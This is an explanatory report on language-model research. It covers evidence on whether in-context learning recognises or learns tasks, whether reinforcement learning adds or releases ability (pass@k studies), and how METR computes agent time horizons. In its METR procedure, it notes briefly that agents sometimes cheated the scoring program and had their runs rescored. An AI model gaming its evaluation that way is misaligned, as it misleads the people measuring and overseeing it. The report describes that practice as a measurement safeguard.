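On the recognition view, the model could already do the task after pretraining, and the examples only show which task the user wants. If so, wrong labels might do little harm, and the model should fail at a task unlike anything in pretraining. On the learning view, the model uses the examples to work out a rule it did not have before. It should then follow whatever rule they show, even a perverse one, and more examples should keep helping.

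### Prediction as a weighted average

The best-known account of recognition is mathematical. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that each training document follows a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it does the same with a prompt:

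P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The second factor is the weight of each concept. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to how common the concept was in training multiplied by the probability of the prompt given that concept.

Suppose a prompt has lines such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". Suppose also that there are only two concepts, sentences that give a nationality and those that give an occupation. The occupation concept was nine times as common in training, but each example in the prompt is five times as probable under the nationality concept. The model gives "Polish" a probability of 0.80 under the nationality concept and 0.02 under the occupation concept.

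| Examples in the prompt | Weight of "nationality" | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The 0.80 figure never changes. The examples contain no information about Marie Curie, and they help only by shifting the model's weight toward the concept under which it already had the answer.

Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept wins as examples accumulate, on two main conditions. It must be one of the concepts in the training data, and each example must supply more evidence than the unnatural jumps between examples destroy. (Ordinary text seldom goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi".)

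They also built an artificial language to test the idea, with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each concept was a different set of probabilities for moving from one hidden state to the next. With 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 4-layer transformer got 60% of answers right and a 16-layer one got 85%. A recurrent network got 96%, so the ability doesn't depend on attention. When the training data had only one concept, extra examples didn't help. They also didn't help when the team tested a model on five concepts it had never seen, as the recognition view predicts.

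### What happens when the labels are wrong

The most surprising evidence for the recognition view came from tests on real language models. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, up to the size of GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They put 16 examples in each prompt, then replaced every label with one drawn at random from the permitted answers. In the mail-order firm's prompt, this would label about half the furious messages "other".

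Scores fell by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, so the models kept most of the benefit of having examples. Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When the examples had no labels, the models scored about as low as with no examples, or lower.

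Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks, if learning means picking up which inputs go with which labels. They accepted that the models did learn in a looser sense, which includes adapting to the format and the range of answers. Some effects were larger than the averages suggest. Random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points on financial news, and making every label wrong lowered the same model's score by nearly 10 points across the classification tasks.

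Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) replied directly in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They argued that 16 examples were too few, that most of the models were small, and that accuracy is a coarse measure, because a model can keep giving the same answer while assigning it a much lower probability. They filled the context window with examples and measured the probability of the right label. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, random labels cut that probability by about 40% on film reviews and 55% on news topics (geometric averages calculated from the reported log-likelihoods). The same model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

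Another way to separate the two views is to reverse the labels, so that the examples mark good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". Jerry Wei and colleagues did this in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), but still scored answers by the true labels. A model that follows the reversed labels should score below 50%, while one that ignores them should keep its original score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every one of its original answers would have given 9.7%. The original GPT-3 fell only to about chance, and smaller models barely changed.

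The team also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no hint of the task. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM beat chance with such labels only at 540 billion parameters. Instruction tuning made PaLM models better at learning from meaningless labels but worse at following reversed ones. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score with meaningless labels by 9.6 points. With reversed labels, the tuned models never scored below chance, as they would have if they had followed the examples.

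Jerry Wei and colleagues say large models can override what they learned in pretraining. Kossen and colleagues think this claim is too strong. In their tests, models learned reversed labels well enough to beat chance but remained much less certain than with normal labels, and adding examples stopped narrowing the gap before the context window was full. The two results are compatible because one team counted right answers and the other measured confidence. The teams disagree about small models, which Kossen and colleagues found were also affected by reversed labels.

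The order of the examples also mattered. Kossen and colleagues gave models a run of examples with normal labels and an equally long run with reversed labels, varying which run came first. An ordinary learning algorithm should reach the same result in either order, but the models favoured whichever rule came last. A person who noticed the rule change halfway through might do the same.

The strongest evidence for learning in this set of experiments comes from a task that could not have been in the training data. Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models which of the two had written each message. Accuracy rose with more examples, and all but one of the models beat chance. The models may well have learned what authorship tests are during training, but they could only have learned how these two people write from the examples in the prompt.

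### How far more examples help

Min and colleagues found that using more than eight examples helped little, whether the labels were correct or random. This fits the recognition explanation, since a few examples are enough to show a format. Kossen and colleagues added examples up to the limit of the context window and found that accuracy soon levelled off, but the probability the model assigned to the right label kept rising. Studies that report only accuracy can therefore miss part of what extra examples do.

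The context window limited how many examples both studies could use. Some 2026 models have million-token windows, which fit about 20,000 labelled messages of 50 tokens each, more than many firms would ever collect for fine-tuning. The plateau with reversed labels might disappear with that many examples, but experiments with 2023 models can't show whether it would.

### Fitting a new function from a prompt

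Private messages are still in English, so a sceptic can say that the model was choosing among styles it already knew. Numbers allow a cleaner test. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million parameters, from scratch on nothing but prompts of this kind:

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, x_new

Each x is a list of 20 random numbers. The function f multiplies them by 20 hidden weights and adds up the results. The weights are different for every prompt. The model has to give f(x_new). Each example supplies one equation in the 20 unknown weights, so 20 examples are just enough to determine them. Least squares, the standard method for such problems, then makes no error.

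The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. It can't have been looking up a remembered function. Its training data included about 32 million sets of weights, but even the best match among those would have given an error of about 0.2. In another run, the training data had only 10,000 sets of weights and the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the model did about as well as before.

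This is good evidence that a transformer can carry out a learning procedure without changing its parameters. It doesn't show that language models do so, because this transformer was trained on a single family of problems and no text.

The result is also consistent with the Bayesian account. If every possible set of weights counts as a concept, the weighted average over all of them gives exactly the least-squares answer for data like this. The same formula describes picking an item from a list when there are five concepts, and what statisticians ordinarily call learning when there are infinitely many. The practical difference is between a model that has a short list of known tasks and one that has a general method for a whole family of tasks.

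### How attention can do a step of gradient descent

Training usually adjusts parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that lowers the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can have the same effect on a small model that exists only in the network's temporary calculations.

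Suppose the prompt has two examples of the rule y = 3x, namely (1, 3) and (2, 6), and asks for y when x is 4. A learner starts with the guess y = wx, with w at 0. One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.2, changes w by

0.2 × average of (y − wx) × x = 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 2 = 1.5

The prediction for x = 4 is now 6. The same number comes out if w is never written down:

0.2 × average of y × (x × 4) = 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) / 2 = 6

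A simplified attention layer does this second calculation. It compares the new input with each earlier input, then adds up the earlier outputs, weighting each by how well its input matches the new one. Further steps raise w to 2.25 and then 2.625, so the prediction goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, approaching 12. In a network with several layers, each layer can perform one step.

A construction on paper doesn't prove that training would find it, so von Oswald and colleagues trained single attention layers on random problems of this type. The layers' predictions matched those of gradient descent almost perfectly. But the layers lacked softmax, the operation that turns the matches into proportions in a normal transformer, and the researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Kossen and colleagues add that such accounts lacked evidence from actual language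 models. Their own results on order and reversed labels are hard to reconcile with plain gradient descent, which would weigh the examples equally.

### Induction heads

Researchers have also looked inside language models for the parts responsible. Each attention layer contains several heads, which are separate units that each decide which earlier tokens to draw on. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic team describes a pair of heads that can continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the text is "lamp river seven lamp":

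1. At each token, a head in an early layer adds a record of the token before it. The position of "river" now carries the information "preceded by lamp".
2. At the second "lamp", a head in a later layer searches for a position with that record and finds "river". This is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "river" forward and raises its probability as the next token.
4. Once "river" has been written, the same process leads to "seven".

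The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so in that narrow sense the model does pick up something new from its prompt. Literal copying can't sort complaints, but a looser version that matches similar tokens instead of identical ones could do more. Olsson and colleagues found heads that seemed to work this way.

Induction heads formed suddenly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and models became much better at using earlier text during the same period. The team measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, which rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. One-layer models can't build the two-step circuit, and they didn't show the jump. When the team changed the design so that one layer was enough, these models improved too.

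In small models with only attention layers, disabling induction heads removed almost all of the gain from context. For large models, the only evidence was that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same point in training. Some other change at that point could have produced both.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Later work suggests that few-shot prompting in larger models does not depend mainly on induction heads. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and recorded the list of numbers that an intermediate layer produced at the last arrow. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and inserted the recorded numbers at the arrow in the same layer.

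Across 18 simple tasks, inserting the vector kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of normal prompting, while models with neither examples nor the vector got only 10% to 20%. The vector could also override the examples in the prompt. When the examples paired each letter with the next one in the alphabet, but the team inserted a vector for capitalizing letters, the model produced capitals 77% of the time.

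Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar vectors to a small number of attention heads. A vector taken from a list of examples could also make the model perform the same task in ordinary prose.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Because some heads do a little of both jobs, Yin and Steinhardt disabled each kind while leaving the strongest heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy by much more than disabling induction heads, which had about as little effect as disabling random heads.

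This conflicts with the Anthropic result mostly because the two teams measured different things. Induction heads had more effect on how much loss dropped between early and late tokens, while function-vector heads had more effect on getting the answer right after ten examples. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, and many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn the more complex function-vector heads.

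A single vector that stands for "translate into English" suggests that the model is recognizing a task it already knows, because the translations themselves must come from its parameters. But Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-token answers, of a kind that models know from pretraining. They warn that harder tasks may need more than one vector.

### Which training data produces the ability

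Chan and colleagues argued in 2022 that the statistical properties of the training data drive in-context learning, and later experiments have shown how these properties can favour recognition or learning. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions like Garg's and varied how much the training functions differed. With little variety, the models handled only functions similar to those in training. Past a certain level of variety, they switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions.

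Training can favour recognising known tasks over learning new ones from the prompt. If the training data contains only 16 tasks, a model gets the lowest training loss by treating every prompt as one of the 16. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a much simpler kind of learner, also trained on only 16 tasks. As its training data grew, the learner first learned the average of the 16 tasks, then came close to a general solution, and finally memorised the 16. More data on the same tasks can therefore make a model worse at new ones. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a related trade-off between identifying the right known task and generalising to unseen ones.

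Even a general learning method has limits. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) starts from the point that examples can't help with a task totally unrelated to anything in pretraining. But a new task can be related to the old ones even if it is their opposite. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses an experiment in which a network had to find the best of several options by trying them. The options with the highest rewards in the test had given the lowest rewards in training. With its parameters frozen, the network still improved as its record of attempts and rewards grew. Relying on memory of the training tasks would have led it to the wrong options, so it must have been learning from the results.

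### Which tasks are recognised and which are learned

When a task is familiar and uses its usual labels, examples help mostly by letting the model recognize the task. This covers much of the testing done on GPT-3, including reading comprehension and film reviews, where the labels add some confidence but the model already has the rule. Recognition can't explain success with private messages, with the labels "foo" and "bar", or with newly drawn functions. In these cases the model has to get the link between input and answer from the prompt, though it uses general skills from training to do so. Reversed labels fall between these two groups, and larger models follow them more.

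One prompt can involve both. The mail-order firm's model can already recognize a complaint, so a few examples mainly set the format, and an occasional wrong label will do little harm. If the firm counts a question about delivery as a complaint only when the parcel is already late, the labels need to be right, because they convey a rule the model couldn't have learned in training. And if the firm's categories clash with the ordinary meaning of their names, renaming them would probably help more than adding examples, because Kossen and colleagues found that models learn arbitrary labels faster than reversed ones.

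## Does reinforcement learning add ability or release it?

Reinforcement learning raises much the same question as examples in a prompt do. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose about fivefold with reinforcement learning. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may have become more reliable at finding solutions it already found occasionally.

On the release view, pretraining sets the limit on what a model can do, and reinforcement learning brings its usual performance closer to that limit. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling. On the addition view, reinforcement learning can raise the limit. If the release view is right, a laboratory that has used up the gains from reinforcement learning needs a better pretrained model to make further progress.

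### Pass@k

Both views predict that the score for a single attempt will rise, so researchers also give models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is 5%, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Training that raised p to 90% would greatly improve the single-attempt score but hardly change pass@64.

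Researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gave the standard estimator. They generate n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 5, the fraction is 56/252 and the estimate is 78%. Putting 2/10 into the simpler formula gives 67%, and its estimates are too low on average. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% within 100 attempts.

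An average over many problems can hide large differences between them. When Kaliaperumal tested a small model on 100 maths problems, sampling four answers to each, the first answer was right on 61 problems and at least one of the four was right on 79. If the model had a 61% chance on every problem, four attempts would have solved about 98. It evidently solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never. If training taught it to give a right answer whenever one of its four was right, its score would rise from 61 to 79 without any added ability.

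### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested maths on six benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also tested programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

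They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 themselves on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on those problems and 821 others. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
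| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem on its first attempt, but it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems when given 256 attempts at each. Training makes favoured solutions more common at the expense of rare ones, and on some problems only a rare one worked.

On the 30 AIME questions from 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. The base model's extra successes could easily be lucky, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the questions that looked guessable and read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. They found sound reasoning at least once on five of the six problems they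 could judge. In programming, where a wrong program seldom passes every test by accident, the base model also overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew.

Methods other than reinforcement learning can raise the limit on what a model can solve. A Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model, however many attempts both were given.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning released existing ability in the training runs that Yue and colleagues examined. But their own run used roughly 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. The losses at 256 attempts were small. On MATH-500, another maths benchmark, the trained model was slightly ahead of its base after 150 steps (97.2% to 96.2%) and fell behind only later.

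*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning might not enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. When all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, they give no training signal, so the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach.

### One problem, or a coin toss

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem worked as well as training on thousands. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so reinforcement learning presumably produced most of the gain by releasing ability the model already had.

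Even random rewards can raise a model's math score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models trained the same way improved little or got worse, and Qwen gained little on the 2025 AIME.

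Some of that gain probably came from memorized problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that putting questions in Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered its score, and that much of the apparent improvement only restored the score it had without the format. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), scores improved only marginally on LiveMathBench, which showed no sign of leaked questions, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

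Leaked questions may be only part of the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that random rewards act mainly by changing how varied a model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, even though there was none to solve. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

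Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so the gains from training on them can't be new mathematical knowledge. A higher benchmark score after training is therefore poor evidence that the training added ability, especially if the benchmark is older than the model. Informative rewards could still add ability.

### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained a model for much longer. It reported that this raised the limit of what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did badly, such as puzzles about shapes made of letters. Progress levelled off after about 3,000 training steps.

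*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts contains a success 1.6% of the time, compared with 40% for a group of 512. Training with the larger group therefore has far more chances to reinforce a rare solution. The model's average maths score rose from 61.69 to 63.03, while more training with 16 attempts raised it only to 62.02. However, these scores measure success on a single attempt, which both views predict will improve.

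Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, ran a more direct test. They turned an old Flash game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen, and wrote new puzzles for it. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions did not help. They then tried giving partial credit for each test a program passed before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 further steps, the model still solved under 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved all of them.

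The 12,800 failures only put the base model's average success rate below about one in 4,000, and those 450 steps alone involved some 345,000 attempts, so the base model may already have been able to produce the solution, but extremely rarely. Defending the release view this way weakens it, though, because an ability that appears once in many thousands of tries is hard to tell from one that is absent. The partial credit also matters, because it supplied information that a pass-or-fail reward did not. Even so, the trained model did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution from those it had practised.

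### Combining skills

Models might also gain new ability by combining old skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two maths skills separately often scored over 69% on each, but almost always failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy on problems that required an unfamiliar strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

Reinforcement learning works better when the training problems are combined. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models also solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training,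 and puzzles that needed new arrangements of operations.

Reinforcement learning may need earlier training to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it extended a model's skill to chains of three to five parts only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. This conflicts with an earlier study in which models learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning alone. The partial credit in the robot puzzles may have had the same effect as the two-part examples, by making the first successes possible.

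### Luck over many steps

The length of a task changes what pass@k can show. Suppose a base model gets each step right 70% of the time, training raises this to 95%, and any error makes the whole attempt fail.

| Steps in the task | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | about 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | about 100% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 18% | 36% |
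| 50 | 0.000002% | 0.0005% | 8% |

On a five-step task, this training seems to release an existing ability, because the base model can also do the task if it gets more attempts. On a 50-step task, it seems to add a new one, because the base model would not succeed in any realistic number of attempts. But the training has the same effect on each step in both cases. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that making single steps more reliable can produce complex abilities the base model lacked.

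Models can fail on chained problems more often than independent errors would predict. In *h1* (2025), a model solved 82.8% of single school maths problems but only 35.1% of chains of two, compared with the 68.5% expected if errors were independent. Carrying a result forward correctly seems to be a separate skill, and training on gradually longer chains improved it.

Two studies from 2026 apply pass@k to agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search a small set of articles. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the base model scored 36.3% with one attempt and the trained model scored 33.5%. The trained model overtook the base model at around four attempts, and within 64 attempts it solved 81 of 100 questions while the base model solved 77. Yue and colleagues had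 found the reverse pattern.

The difference is small. After training, the model solved five questions it had missed before and missed one it had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on expert demonstrations of the same 200 training problems, since nine questions were solved only by the model trained with reinforcement learning and one only by the fine-tuned model. Zhai and colleagues call the result an expansion of ability, but they say it works by reweighting strategies the base model already had.

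Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents kept their lead over base models as the number of attempts grew. But when the trained and base models faced the same situation partway through a programming task, the trained one chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time. After the researchers inserted an error, that rose to 67.3%, and the trained agent finished 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Much of its gain was the ability to recover from errors. Recovery takes time, and with a quarter of the usual number of turns the trained agent did worse than the base model, solving 29.2% of problems in eight attempts, compared with 34.0%.

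Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable the trained agent's successful runs were under each model. The individual actions were plausible under the base model, but the trained model gave a whole run about e²²⁸, or 10⁹⁹, times the probability that the base model did. The base model is therefore extremely unlikely to reproduce such a run by luck. However, the ratio applies to the exact wording of everything the agent wrote, and a great many other runs would also succeed. The base model's chance of success is the total probability of all successful runs, which only repeated attempts can estimate.

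### What the 2026 proofs show

The Navier–Stokes proof was not in any training text, so the system that found it did more than repeat known solutions. Unguided retries could not plausibly have produced the proof either, because it is long and one wrong step can invalidate the rest.

The proof shows that such systems can find new mathematics, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. The model also had stronger pretraining than its predecessors, thousands of copies worked at once, and agents could build on one another's partial results. OpenAI has not published a run in which the pretrained model, without reinforcement learning, had the same tools and the same 130 billion tokens.

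### An experiment that would separate the views

For one-answer maths problems and training runs of modest size, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning releases ability the base model already has. The case that it adds ability is stronger for long tasks, and for unfamiliar tasks where training gave partial credit. Some of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. Almost nothing is new if the base model only needs some chance of showing an ability for it to count as old, because a program that typed random tokens would eventually write a correct proof. If an ability is instead new once people can rely on it, nearly all successful training adds ability. Reliability matters to users who can't check answers, since a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use to them.

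A better experiment would use tasks of 1, 5, 20 and 50 steps in an invented language, like the one in the robot puzzles, so that no solution could have appeared in the pretraining data. The base model would get the best prompt its testers could find and as many attempts as the trained model had made during training. In a third system, the base model would write many candidate actions at each step, and a reliable checker would pick one.

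If this third system matched the trained model on the long tasks, the base model could already produce every necessary step, and training would have taught it which steps to choose. If the third system failed at steps that the trained model took easily, training would have added some ability to produce individual steps. The researchers could then change the rules of the language and test all three systems again, to see whether the trained model had learned a method or only the solutions to one family of puzzles.

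## What the length of tasks shows about the speed of progress

An agent that gets each step right slightly more often can finish much longer tasks, so the length of the tasks it completes is a sensitive measure of progress. Task length also has no ceiling, whereas a score on SWE-bench Verified can't go above 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into METR's best-known measure, the time horizon.

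### How METR calculates a time horizon

1. **Tasks.** METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores the result of each one.
2. **Human times.** METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
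3. **Agent runs.** The agent attempts each task six times. Staff look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program and rescore them.
4. **Curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
5. **Horizon.** The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

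Suppose an agent tries 40 tasks once each, ten at each of four lengths. These numbers are invented.

| Human time | Successes out of 10 | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 9% |

The curve that makes these results most probable is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.76 × d))

Here d is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach two hours. It is 3 for a 15-minute task and −1 for a four-hour task. For a two-hour task, d is 0 and the model's chance of success is 50%, so its 50% horizon is two hours. The chance is 80% when d is 1.82, which gives an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes.

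The same curve gives a 99% horizon of under two minutes, but the shortest task in the example took 15 minutes, so that figure would be little better than a guess. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones.

The wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is normal. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests one way to think about it. If an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 39 minutes, close to the figure in the example.

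A model with a five-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours. Agents usually finish sooner than a person, largely because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go.

At its time horizon, a model succeeds half the time on average, but its chances can vary widely between tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have helped on only about a third of them.

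### The doubling times

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. They predicted that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. A working month is about 90 times o3's horizon, or six and a half doublings, which would take a little under four years at seven months each.

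In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. A doubling time converts to yearly growth like this:

growth per year = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
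| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. (METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the first row uses their old estimates in both columns.)

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in later years. But switching to the new tasks raised the estimated growth rate since 2023, because it lowered the estimates for earlier models and raised them for later ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

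The new set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR measured human times for only five of these and relied on estimates for the other 26. So the measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, which now matter most.

### Errors in the human times

An error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people can make the horizons wrong without changing their growth rate. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon should be twice as long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate.

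*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

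The growth rate would change if the error depended on a task's length. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR has not released the necessary data.

Longer tasks also aren't always harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to be curved, whereas METR's method uses a straight line. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes and then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

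GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour by early 2025. Much of that 17-fold gain came in the easier range, so the chart probably overstates progress in those two years. The easier range can't explain the growth since then, because the rise from an hour to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 was entirely in the harder range.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

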